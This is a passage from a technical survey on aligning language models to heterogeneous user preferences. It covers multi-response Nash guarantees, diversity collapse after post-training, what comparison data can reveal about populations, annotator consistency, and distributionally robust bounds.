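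$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(\pi')\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(\pi_t)+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}\;\le\;\frac{1}{k+1}+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of regret. The second holds because a response from $\pi_t$ can't beat $k$ others from the same policy more than one time in $k+1$. The stored policies therefore win at least

$$\frac{k}{k+1}-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

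This is Cai and Zheng's bound. For common algorithms, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With 1,000 possible responses, the textbook regret bound for multiplicative weights is $\sqrt{T\ln(1000)/2}$, so reducing the error to one percentage point takes at most about 34,500 rounds. COMAL's experiments ran for 18 rounds. Fewer rounds than the bound may be enough in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

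For a population of rankings, the developer may not need to keep every policy. The win rate is concave in the policy's probabilities, so drawing each of the $k$ samples from a separately chosen past policy works at least as well as drawing them all from the same one. The developer could therefore train one model to imitate the average policy and sample from that model, although imitation errors would weaken the guarantee.

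Cai and Zheng also give a method that needs only one policy when the opponent draws $\ell$ independent samples from a single policy, which includes every single-response opponent when $\ell=1$. If both sides use the same policy and ties go to each side with probability proportional to its number of tied responses, the side with $k$ samples wins $k/(k+\ell)$ of the time. Changing both sides in the same way doesn't change this win rate, so the effect of a small change to one side exactly cancels the effect of the same change to the other. Two copies that start identical therefore make identical updates, and the developer needs to train only one of them.

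To find the update, the developer estimates how often the set of $k$ responses would win if one of them were a particular response. Suppose the policy for the example population outputs A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, with $k=2$ and $\ell=1$.

| Game | Win rate with A | Win rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| One response each | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Two responses against one, one of the two fixed | 66.3% | 70.4% |

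Ordinary self-play makes A even more common. The new method instead makes B more common, because the other sample will probably be A already. The two win rates become equal when A's share is 65%, which is the best mix for two samples when each response has many wordings.

The latest policy converges to a solution if COMAL is the update rule and the starting model meets the same assumption as before. The result doesn't establish how many rounds this takes. Cai and Zheng describe an implementation but report no experiments with language models. They expect the extra sampling to be manageable for moderate $k$.

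### More opponents do not ensure more variety

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, also train a policy against several others at once. In their method, MNPO, the opponents can be earlier versions of the model, and the update is

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P\big(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

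where $n$ is the number of players. The first factor is a geometric average of the opponents' policies, and the second rewards a high average win rate against them. Wu and colleagues argue that facing several opponents makes training more stable and represents diverse preferences better.

But a response that beats each opponent separately may not beat all of them at once. When win rates are averaged, the ordinary Nash policy is still an equilibrium, and in the example it always gives A. Wu and colleagues' general objective compares one response with a whole group, which is closer to Cai and Zheng's game, but their update averages pairwise win rates.

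Wu and colleagues report that MNPO consistently outperformed existing Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks, including with heterogeneous annotators. They also introduce a version whose players have different sources of preferences. This version performed well but has no convergence guarantee. These results support MNPO as a way to train a model that gives one response, but they don't show that several samples from it would satisfy more users.

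### How much variety does training remove?

Showing a user several responses helps only if the responses differ, and post-training (everything after the initial training on text) tends to make them more alike. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviews studies that found this after reinforcement learning and even after fine-tuning on example answers. Many of them measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Cai and Zheng cite a 2025 study by Yue and others in which reinforcement learning lowered pass@k for large $k$, meaning that the original model solved more problems than the reinforcement-trained one when both had many attempts.

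*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. It finds that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights, not in the format in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, so dropping that format is unlikely to restore diversity. Prompting the model for a different point of view may not work well either, since *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) identifies a loss of "in-context steerability", the ability to change a model's perspective through its prompt.

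Most of these measurements don't show whether users would have wanted the missing responses. Pass@k counts correct answers, and other measures count differences in wording or meaning. The earlier finding by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, that only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values, is more relevant to a guarantee about users.

Developers usually try to limit the loss of diversity by using a strong KL penalty, stopping training early, or sampling more randomly from the finished model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the problem persists even with careful tuning, because it comes from maximising the average reward. A response that is already common gets rewarded more often, which makes it more common. The paper proposes *inverse probability scaling* as a remedy.

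In a simple version of this idea, the developer divides a response's reward by the probability that the policy gives it. A rare response then earns more each time it appears, which makes up for how seldom that happens. Training settles when each response's probability is proportional to its original reward. The result for the example population depends on which reward the developer chooses:

| Reward | A | B | C |
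|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who rank the response first | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Borda score | 37% | 48% | 15% |

With the first reward, the policy is the 55–45 mix of A and B from the previous section, which is close to the best mix for two samples if identical responses count as wins. With the second, the policy looks more varied, but 15% of its samples are C, even though everyone prefers B to C. Developers should therefore measure whether a set of responses contains each user's preferred response, as well as how different the responses are.

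### Choosing from the list

Someone still has to pick a response, and Cai and Zheng acknowledge that users may not want to read a long list. Most of the benefit comes from the first few responses. A second response adds about 17 points to the guarantee, but a tenth adds less than one. If each additional response takes the same effort to read, a short list is probably the best compromise.

Alternatively, a second model can choose on the user's behalf, using what it knows about the user and their past choices. Its mistakes reduce the guarantee. If it finds the user's favourite 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random, regardless of who the user is, the guarantee for a population of rankings falls from 90% to 77% for nine responses and from 67% to 62% for two. The model may also make mistakes more often with longer lists, which would further reduce their advantage.

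Mistakes that always affect the same users are worse. Suppose the list contains A and B, and the selector is an ordinary reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons. In the example, this model scores B above A, so it picks B for everyone, including the 55% who prefer A. A selector that follows the majority picks A for everyone, as the Nash policy does. Both selectors give every user the same response, so the list has no benefit even though it contains every user's favourite. To preserve the benefit, the selector has to predict what a particular user wants, which it can't learn from pooled comparisons that don't record who made each choice.

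## What can comparison data reveal about the population behind it?

To choose a list of responses that suits a population, or one response that suits a particular user, a developer needs to know which preferences tend to occur in the same person. Anonymous comparisons of two responses provide little of this information, no matter how many are collected.

### Different populations with the same comparisons

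The pairwise preference matrix is enough to calculate any population win rate when each side gives one response, but not when users choose from a set of responses. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

In each population in the table, annotators split 50 to 50 on every pair of the responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, so all three populations have the same matrix.

| Population | Rank $b$ first | Rank $b$ last | $\{a,c\}$ wins against $b$ | $\{a,b\}$ wins against $c$ |
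|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rankings are equally common | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Half rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$, half the reverse | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Half rank $b$ first, half rank it last, with $a$ and $c$ in random order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Showing $a$ and $c$ gives every user their favourite unless some users rank $b$ first. If the two camps instead ranked $b$ over $a$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ over $b$, the matrix would be the same, but the right pair to show would be $b$ and $c$. A developer who has only the matrix can't tell which pair to show, or whether any pair is better than the others.

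Users who rank $b$ first prefer it in both of its comparisons, users who rank it second prefer it in one, and users who rank it last prefer it in neither. Adding up the two shares therefore gives

$$\Pr[b\text{ first}]-\Pr[b\text{ last}]=P(b\succ a)+P(b\succ c)-1.$$

The matrix determines the difference between how many users rank a response first and how many rank it last, but not either number. A response that half the users rank first and half rank last can look the same as one that everybody ranks in the middle.

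The example population with the detailed response A is an exception because everyone in it prefers B to C. That leaves only three possible rankings, and the other two entries of the matrix determine their shares. Without such unanimity, three pairwise shares can't determine the shares of six rankings.

### What a choice among three responses adds

If each user picked a favourite from all three responses, $b$ would get 33%, 0% or 50% of the choices, and the developer could tell the populations apart. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, make a more general claim about this kind of question. In their model, each response has a list of features, $\psi(x,y)$, such as its relevance and its style, and user $i$ gives each feature a weight. The user's reward is the weighted sum

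$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i^{\top}\psi(x,y),$$

and choices follow the Plackett–Luce model. The developer wants to learn how the weights $\theta_i$ vary across the population. The data *identify* this distribution if no other distribution would produce the same data with infinitely many users.

One comparison per user is not enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with an example in which half the users have weights $\theta$ and the other half have the opposite weights, $-\theta$. Their preferences cancel out, so a randomly chosen user is equally likely to prefer either response in any pair. This is true for any $\theta$, including zero, which describes indifferent users, so the data can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

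Suppose half the users give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would if all users were indifferent. But in a three-way choice, the second response gets only 12% of the votes and the others get 44% each, while indifferent users would give each response a third.

For choices among three or more responses, Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Fox and others proved in 2012 for models of consumer choice. One choice per user then identifies the distribution of weights, under these conditions:

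- Rewards are linear in features that the developer knows.
- The features vary continuously over a range that includes zero.
- The responses that a user sees do not depend on the user's weights.
- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The third condition holds if the developer assigns prompts at random. It probably fails when users write their own prompts, because people who want different things from a model also ask it different questions.

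Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons are insufficient when each user makes only one, though they describe the result as holding for any finite amount of data per user. Their counterexample no longer works when each user makes two comparisons. In the population with rewards of 2, 0 and −2, a user who compares the first two responses twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, while an indifferent user does so 50% of the time. Many sufficiently varied comparisons from one person identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

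The researchers also tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice between short self-descriptions, and models then sorted the users into hidden types. When three-way choices replaced binary ones, accuracy for the two opposite personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large dataset with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since choosing a favourite among three options provides two pairwise comparisons.

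The theorem depends heavily on the linear model. Another original calculation shows that for populations of rankings in general, three-way questions are not enough to design longer lists. Suppose there are four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and users rank the first three in random order relative to each other. In one population, 75% of users rank $d$ second and 25% rank it last. In a second, 25% rank $d$ first and 75% rank it third. If users ranked any three of the four responses, both populations would give exactly the same results. But the set $\{a,b,c\}$ wins against $d$ every time in the first population, because nobody there ranks $d$ first, and only 75% of the time in the second. To find out how $k$ responses do against one, the developer in general has to ask users to choose among $k+1$.

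Some developers already collect data that shows each labeler's favourite among several responses. For example, OpenAI collected complete rankings for InstructGPT, which show the favourite in any subset of the ranked responses. The usual loss then splits each ranking into pairs, which discards the information about larger sets.

### Linking answers to the same person

Developers can also learn more by recording which answers came from the same person. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three quantities that a split vote on one question can conceal. If we count a vote for A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and no preference as 0, they are:

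- the *average direction*, $\mu$, which is the mean vote
- the *persistent disagreement*, $\tau$, which is the variance between people's individual average votes
- the *non-binary share*, $\alpha$, which is the share of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or "can't say" if the interface allowed them.

Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. A 55 to 45 split could come from the firm camps and wavering users described earlier, but also from a population in which 10% firmly prefer A and 90% have no preference and toss a fair coin. Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ with $\alpha\le1-|\mu|$ and $\tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2$ is possible.

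Asking the same people twice reveals $\tau$, because

$$\Pr[\text{two people disagree}]-\Pr[\text{one person disagrees with themselves}]=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the three populations used earlier to separate noise from heterogeneity, persistent disagreement is 0 when everyone wavers, 0.99 when there are two firm camps, and 0.63 when there are two camps whose members sometimes slip. A developer can learn $\alpha$ by letting annotators abstain, but needs both additions to learn all three quantities.

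The theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, whether $\tau$ and $\alpha$ for one question are above or below some threshold, and both are at least 0.1 away from it. The guarantee then requires about 15,300 repeated pairs of answers, 61,300 ordinary labels and 960 labels with an option to abstain. This bound is cautious. In simulations with slightly larger distances from the threshold, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds per question were enough to classify the questions reliably. Saravanan and colleagues generated these data from their own model, so the simulations don't show how well the method would work with people.

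People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. That would make wavering look like firm disagreement.

### Correcting for differences in intensity

Answers from the same person also help with average utility. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn which response has the highest average reward from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two types of user whose choices vary smoothly with their rewards. But two labels per person are enough for an approximate correction. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap between two responses and $V$ is the variance of that gap across users, then

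$$P(y\succ y')\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. The two labels from each person can be about different prompts, because Shirali and colleagues fit a model that predicts how likely one person is to give any two answers.

In the earlier example, 30% of users gain 4 units from a response and 70% lose 1, so the average gap is 0.5. The first term alone predicts that the response wins 62.2% of comparisons, but it actually wins 48.3%. Adding the second term with the true variance, 5.25, lowers the prediction to 47.1%.

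In practice the developer has to estimate the variance from choices, and the estimate can be much too low when preferences are strong, because the logistic curve is flat in that range. In this example, Shirali and colleagues' formula gives a variance of 1.93 even with unlimited data and the correct average gap, and the prediction falls only to 56.7%. This may help explain why a correction stronger than the theoretical one worked better in their simulations.

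*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* studies what is needed to recover the exact order of average utilities. In its model, each sampled user compares the same two options on the same task $d$ times, and the answers are independent. Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. The paper proves that the required $d$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and that no method can improve on this rate.

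The lower bound arises because $d$ answers from each user reveal only the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$, where $p$ is the probability that a user prefers the first option. The chance of any sequence of $d$ answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$, so two populations with the same averages produce the same distribution of answers. But utility depends on the log-odds of $p$, which is not a polynomial, so the average utility gap can still be positive in one population and negative in the other.

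Estimating each person's utility gap separately and averaging the results is an obvious method, but a poor one. If a user picks the same option every time, the estimated gap is infinite, and capping it at the largest possible gap introduces a bias. The number of comparisons per user then has to grow at least in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$. One remedy is to replace the estimate for a user who picks the first option $W$ times with

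$$\frac1\beta\big(H_W-H_{d-W}\big),\qquad H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k,$$

where $H_0=0$ and $\beta$ is, as before, how reliably choices follow utilities. For the 30–70 population, a calculation with this formula gives an average with the wrong sign if each user makes up to four comparisons, and the right sign from five onwards.

More decisive users make the problem harder, because a user who almost always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is. The paper's bound on the bias falls below 0.005 with 14 comparisons per user at $\beta=1$, but only with about 480 at $\beta=5$. Other estimators may need fewer comparisons.

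Another method in the same paper avoids asking every user so many questions. It draws a random number of comparisons for each user and gives more weight to the rare long sequences. In simulations, the average number of comparisons per user ranged from 1 to 2.24, depending on how close the options were. The developer must still be able to ask some users many questions, and the number of users has to grow roughly in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$. By comparison, an early LMArena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

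### Labels from every type of user

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can train a policy directly towards the highest average reward if they know the types of user in the population and can get one label from each type for every pair of responses. The training uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

This works because of a property of the Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$, the odds that this type prefers the first response are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying the odds for all types gives

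$$\frac{\Pr[\text{all prefer the first}]}{\Pr[\text{all prefer the second}]}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

The odds among unanimous pairs thus depend only on the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap multiplied by the number of types. With three types and gaps of 2, 2 and −1, all three prefer the first response in 20.9% of cases and the second in 1.0%. The ratio is about 20, or $e^3$, and dividing the exponent by the three types gives the correct average gap of 1. But the developer has to discard the other 78% of the data.

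Unanimity quickly becomes rare as the number of types grows. Ten types who are indifferent between two responses would all agree once in 512 cases. If two types hold firmly opposite views, as in the example population on A and B, they never agree, and the method provides no information about that pair.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of annotator, any loss that trains one policy directly and is certain to yield the right policy with enough data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Roughly, this is because the probability of a particular split depends on each type's own reward gap, while a single policy represents only the average.

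A developer can use all the data by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the comparisons with the result. This avoids the conflict but takes more training and storage. The developer must also know the types and decide how much weight to give each one.

In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels instead of one random user's label per pair raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew the three simulated labels for each pair until all three matched, so they never discarded a pair. The test therefore shows the benefit of the correct objective without its main drawback, which is that pairs must be discarded when real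 annotators disagree, since they can't keep relabeling a pair until they agree.

### Do annotators have stable preferences?

All these methods assume that a person's answers reflect something stable, whether a ranking, a set of utilities or a fixed probability of choosing each response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this stability in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points.

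The researchers used text embeddings to find very similar items that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs rated by the same person | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 16.3 points |

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt, response and model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no real preference and answered because the task required an answer. They classified another 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement failures, such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares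 describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgement about what someone could reasonably have a view on.

The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators. In three of the pairs, both prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and rated a reworded version 0.

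In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that inconsistency is not just random error, which would largely average out over many annotators.

Filtering for consistency does not necessarily produce better verdicts. Someone who gives every prompt a rating of 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and high ratings could come from people who rate everything near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the resulting reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so screening people by those traits would not remove it.

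These results come from ratings, and comparing two concrete responses may be easier than placing one on a scale. The results are still a reason to be careful about relying on a single label per person. If the person has no view, a developer who personalises the model using that label is fitting it to noise.

Repeated questions help find non-attitudes, but they can't separate different tastes from different readings of the task. One annotator may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so their answers add to the persistent disagreement $\tau$ even if they would agree given the same definition. For this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend statistical tests of whether a question works the same way in different groups, and interviews with annotators about how they understood it.

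### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice also hides whether someone would have accepted both responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable, and to explain why. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, and three participants judged each one. Of the 107 prompts, 85 (79%) had at least two responses that a majority of their three judges accepted. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so a rule that selects a single winner would have needed a tie-break.

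Chua and colleagues conclude that picking one winner discards responses that have majority support. Some of the written explanations support this. For example, on a question about how to show solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgement were an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses with majority support. Under a stricter standard, which requires all three participants to accept a response, 21.5% of prompts had at least two acceptable responses, compared with about 18% for random draws. The figures therefore show that these participants accepted most responses, but provide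 little evidence that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. The sample is also small, and Chua and colleagues do not present it as representative of Malaysia.

Even so, the study illustrates that a developer can't judge from comparison data alone how serious a disagreement is. In the example population, 45% of users rank A last. Giving everyone A does little harm if most of those users would still accept it, but it is a serious failure if they find it useless. Chua and colleagues also point out that a forced-choice format produces a winner whether or not people see one, so a clear result may partly reflect the format.

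### What annotation projects record

How developers recruit and check annotators affects which disagreements reach the data at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- *Extension*: they apply the developers' own standards to cases that the developers have no time to judge.
- *Evidence*: they provide information about something else, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive.
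- *Authority*: they help decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their criteria for selecting labelers was at least 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. Anthropic's researchers, in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter annotators by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence. He cites "jury learning" as an example of authority. This 2022 proposal models each annotator separately and lets the developer decide whose views count and in what proportion.

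If annotators are supposed to apply the developers' judgement, disagreement is an error, and it makes sense to screen for agreement and keep only the majority label. But if they are supposed to represent a population, the same screening removes information the developers want. Suppose 30% of the screening questions are matters of taste on which the developers side with the same 55% of the population, and everyone agrees on the rest. The other 45% then agree with the developers on only 70% of the questions. If the developers reject everyone who agrees with them less than 75% of the time, the remaining annotators all side with the majority on matters of taste, and repeating the questions will not reveal that 45% of the population disagrees.

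Coyne also warns that vague instructions mix the three roles. Annotators told only that a response should be helpful, truthful and harmless may apply the company's policy, their community's standards or their own. He suggests this may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. Mixing the roles would also make disagreement about the task look like disagreement about the response. He recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right role for each, so that a project might use experts for medical accuracy and a representative sample for matters of taste.

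Most public datasets are poorly suited to checking any of this afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded questions or timing information that these checks require.

### What each guarantee needs

The following table lists the data that would support each kind of guarantee, assuming that the annotators are representative and answer sincerely.

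| Guarantee | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| One response wins often enough against any other | The share of people who prefer each response in every pair, from anonymous annotators |
| A set of $k$ responses wins often enough against any other response | How often each response is the favourite in sets of up to $k+1$, also from anonymous annotators |
| One response wins often enough within each of several known groups | Pairwise shares for each group, so every label needs the annotator's group |
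| The response has the highest average utility | Repeated comparisons by the same people, and a model that links choices to utilities |
| A particular user gets a response they prefer | Many comparisons from that user, or a few that a model can combine with data from similar users |
| Most users find the response acceptable | A separate judgement of whether each response is acceptable |

A developer who wants average utility needs only anonymous comparisons if they accept the Nash policy's approximate guarantee. Nothing in the table requires the developer to collect the richest data for every prompt. Saravanan and colleagues suggest using ordinary labels for most questions and repeating only a small subset.

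Some of the missing information is easy to keep. A random identifier shows which labels came from the same person without revealing who that person is, and storing complete rankings takes no more annotation than splitting them into pairs. If a developer publishes only the anonymous pairs, nobody else can reconstruct the complete rankings or work out which labels came from the same person.

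## What happens to a guarantee when the users differ from the annotators?

A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, but only on average over the population $D$ that supplied the comparisons. The people who later use the model may want different things. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences vary with region, demographic group and language, and change over time. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds selection bias, which arises when annotators aren't a random sample of users.

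*Distributional robustness* means that a guarantee holds for every population in an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal U$, and not only for $D$. Together with robustness against every opponent, it requires

$$\min_{D'\in\,\mathcal U}\;\min_{\pi'}\;W_{D'}(\pi,\pi')\;\ge\;c.$$

The game-based guarantees hold for the worst-case opponent but not for the worst-case population of users. They still limit how badly a policy can do with new users, because every per-user win rate lies between 0 and 1. The next three bounds use only this fact. They are original calculations, not published results.

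### If the population changes a little

The *total variation distance* between two populations is the smallest share of users that one would have to replace to turn one population into the other:

$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_i\big|D'(i)-D(i)\big|,$$

where $i$ runs over the types of user. For any policy and opponent,

$$W_{D'}-W_D=\sum_i\big(D'(i)-D(i)\big)\,w_i\;\ge\;-\!\!\sum_{i:\,D'(i)<D(i)}\!\!\big(D(i)-D'(i)\big)=-\delta.$$

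The inequality covers the worst case, in which the policy always won with the users who left and always loses with those who replaced them. Since it holds for each opponent, the worst-opponent win rate also falls by at most $\delta$. If 15% of users change, a 50% guarantee becomes 35%, and the 90% guarantee for nine responses becomes 75%.

In the example population, "always A" beats "always B" 55% of the time. If the share of users who like detail falls from 55% to 40%, the win rate falls by the same 15 points, because "always A" wins every time with those users and never with the others.

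Policies that treat the groups more evenly lose less when the group sizes differ from those assumed. Against "always B", a coin toss between A and B has a win rate of 75% with one group and 25% with the other, so its average falls by only 7.5 points, from 52.5% to 45%. For the equilibrium policy designed for two samples, the worst-opponent win rate falls from 87.6% to 83.5%, if identical responses count as wins. Varying the responses therefore also reduces the loss from misjudging the group sizes.

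The bound can be very loose. When two single responses are compared, only the pairwise shares matter, so the win rate can't fall by more than the largest change in any share. Two of the populations in the previous section, one with all six rankings equally common and one with two groups with opposite rankings, have the same pairwise shares. We would have to replace two thirds of the users to turn one population into the other, but no win rate between single responses would change.

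### What a subgroup can expect

Now suppose that a policy gives $k$ responses and meets the $k/(k+1)$ guarantee. It then loses at most $1/(k+1)$ of all comparisons with any single-response opponent. In the worst case, all these losses fall on one subgroup $S$. If that subgroup makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, its average win rate is still at least

$$\mathbb E\big[w_i\mid i\in S\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{\alpha(k+1)}.$$

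| Subgroup's share of users | 4 responses | 9 responses | 19 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | No guarantee | 0% | 50% |

The guarantee for four responses does not protect a 20% minority. Suppose 80% of users rank A first, and the rest rank B first and A last. A policy that gives four copies of A beats "always B" 80% of the time, which meets the requirement, but it loses every time for the minority. With nine responses, the required win rate is 90%, so the policy has to include B at least half the time.

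The bound covers every subgroup, even one nobody has thought of, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to it. But the bound is weak for small groups. For example, it takes 199 responses to guarantee a 1% minority half of its comparisons.

The same reasoning applies to any new population in which no type of user is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. Suppose only half of the original population uses the product. The total variation distance between the original population and the users is 50%, so the earlier bound reduces a 90% guarantee to 40%. But no type has become more than twice as common, so the loss rate can at most double, from 10% to 20%, and the policy still wins at least 80% of the time.

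### If any population is possible

If the ambiguity set contains every population, it includes a population made up entirely of users like the one with the lowest win rate. Averaging over users therefore can't raise the guarantee above that user's win rate.

As before, the hardest opponent for any user always gives that user's favourite response, and the policy can only match it. With $m$ different favourites, and identical responses counting as wins, the best worst-case value for one response is therefore $1/m$, which the policy reaches by giving all the favourites equally often. With $k$ independent samples from that policy, the value rises to

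$$1-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^k,$$

and no other policy does better with independent samples. For ten favourites, this is 10% with one response, 41% with five and 65% with ten. If the policy instead draws $k$ different favourites at random, the value is $k/m$, so ten responses satisfy everyone.

Unlike $k/(k+1)$, these values depend on how many different favourites there are. Reaching 90% with independent samples takes about 2.3 responses per favourite when $m$ is large. Users who can choose among all possible texts may have almost as many favourites as there are people, which makes this standard unreachable for a policy that can't tell users apart, so a developer who wants a useful guarantee has to exclude some populations.

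### How ambiguity sets restrict the users

Most ambiguity sets contain every population within some distance of the annotators' population. The measure of distance reflects an assumption about how users can differ. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the kind of set and its radius both determine which changes the guarantee covers.

A total variation set with radius $\delta$ allows a share $\delta$ of the users to be replaced by anyone, including people whose rankings no annotator held. It suits a developer who trusts most of the sample but knows nothing about the rest. Total variation counts all replacements equally, whether the new users disagree with those they replace about one pair of responses or about everything.

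**KL divergence.** Populations in a KL set can differ from the annotators only in how common each existing type is. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)$ is infinite if $D'$ contains a type that is missing from $D$, so if no annotator spoke Swahili and Swahili speakers have distinctive preferences, no KL set includes a population with Swahili speakers. Types that are rare among the annotators also get little protection. Raising a group from 45% to 54% of the population requires a divergence of 0.016, but raising one from 1% to 10%, also nine points, requires 0.144.

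Pinsker's inequality, $\delta\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, converts a KL radius into the earlier bound. The move from 55–45 to 40–60 has a KL divergence of 0.045, so the loss is at most about 15 points.

A related measure is the χ² divergence, $\sum_i (D'(i)-D(i))^2/D(i)$. *DARC* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among a model's responses, shows that the worst case over a χ² set is the mean score minus a penalty for how much the scores vary. For win rates and a small enough radius $\rho$, the penalty is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation across users. Against "always B", "always A" has twice the standard deviation of the coin toss, so its penalty is twice as large.

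**Wasserstein distance.** This is the smallest average distance by which users have to move to turn one population into the other:

$$\mathcal W_c(D,D')=\inf\;\mathbb E\big[c(i,i')\big],$$

where the infimum is over all ways of matching users $i$ in $D$ with users $i'$ in $D'$. The developer chooses the cost $c$, which measures how different two users are. One option is to count the pairs of responses that two users rank in opposite order. A radius of 0.15 then lets 15% of users swap only A and B, or 7.5% of users move from A over B over C to B over C over A, which reverses two pairs. The set can therefore include rankings that no annotator held, but large changes of taste use up the radius faster than small ones.

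This seems realistic for gradual cultural change, provided the cost reflects how people's preferences change. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, it may not. Discrete groups often have no natural cost. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, therefore set the distance between any two different groups to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between two sets of group shares then equals total variation.

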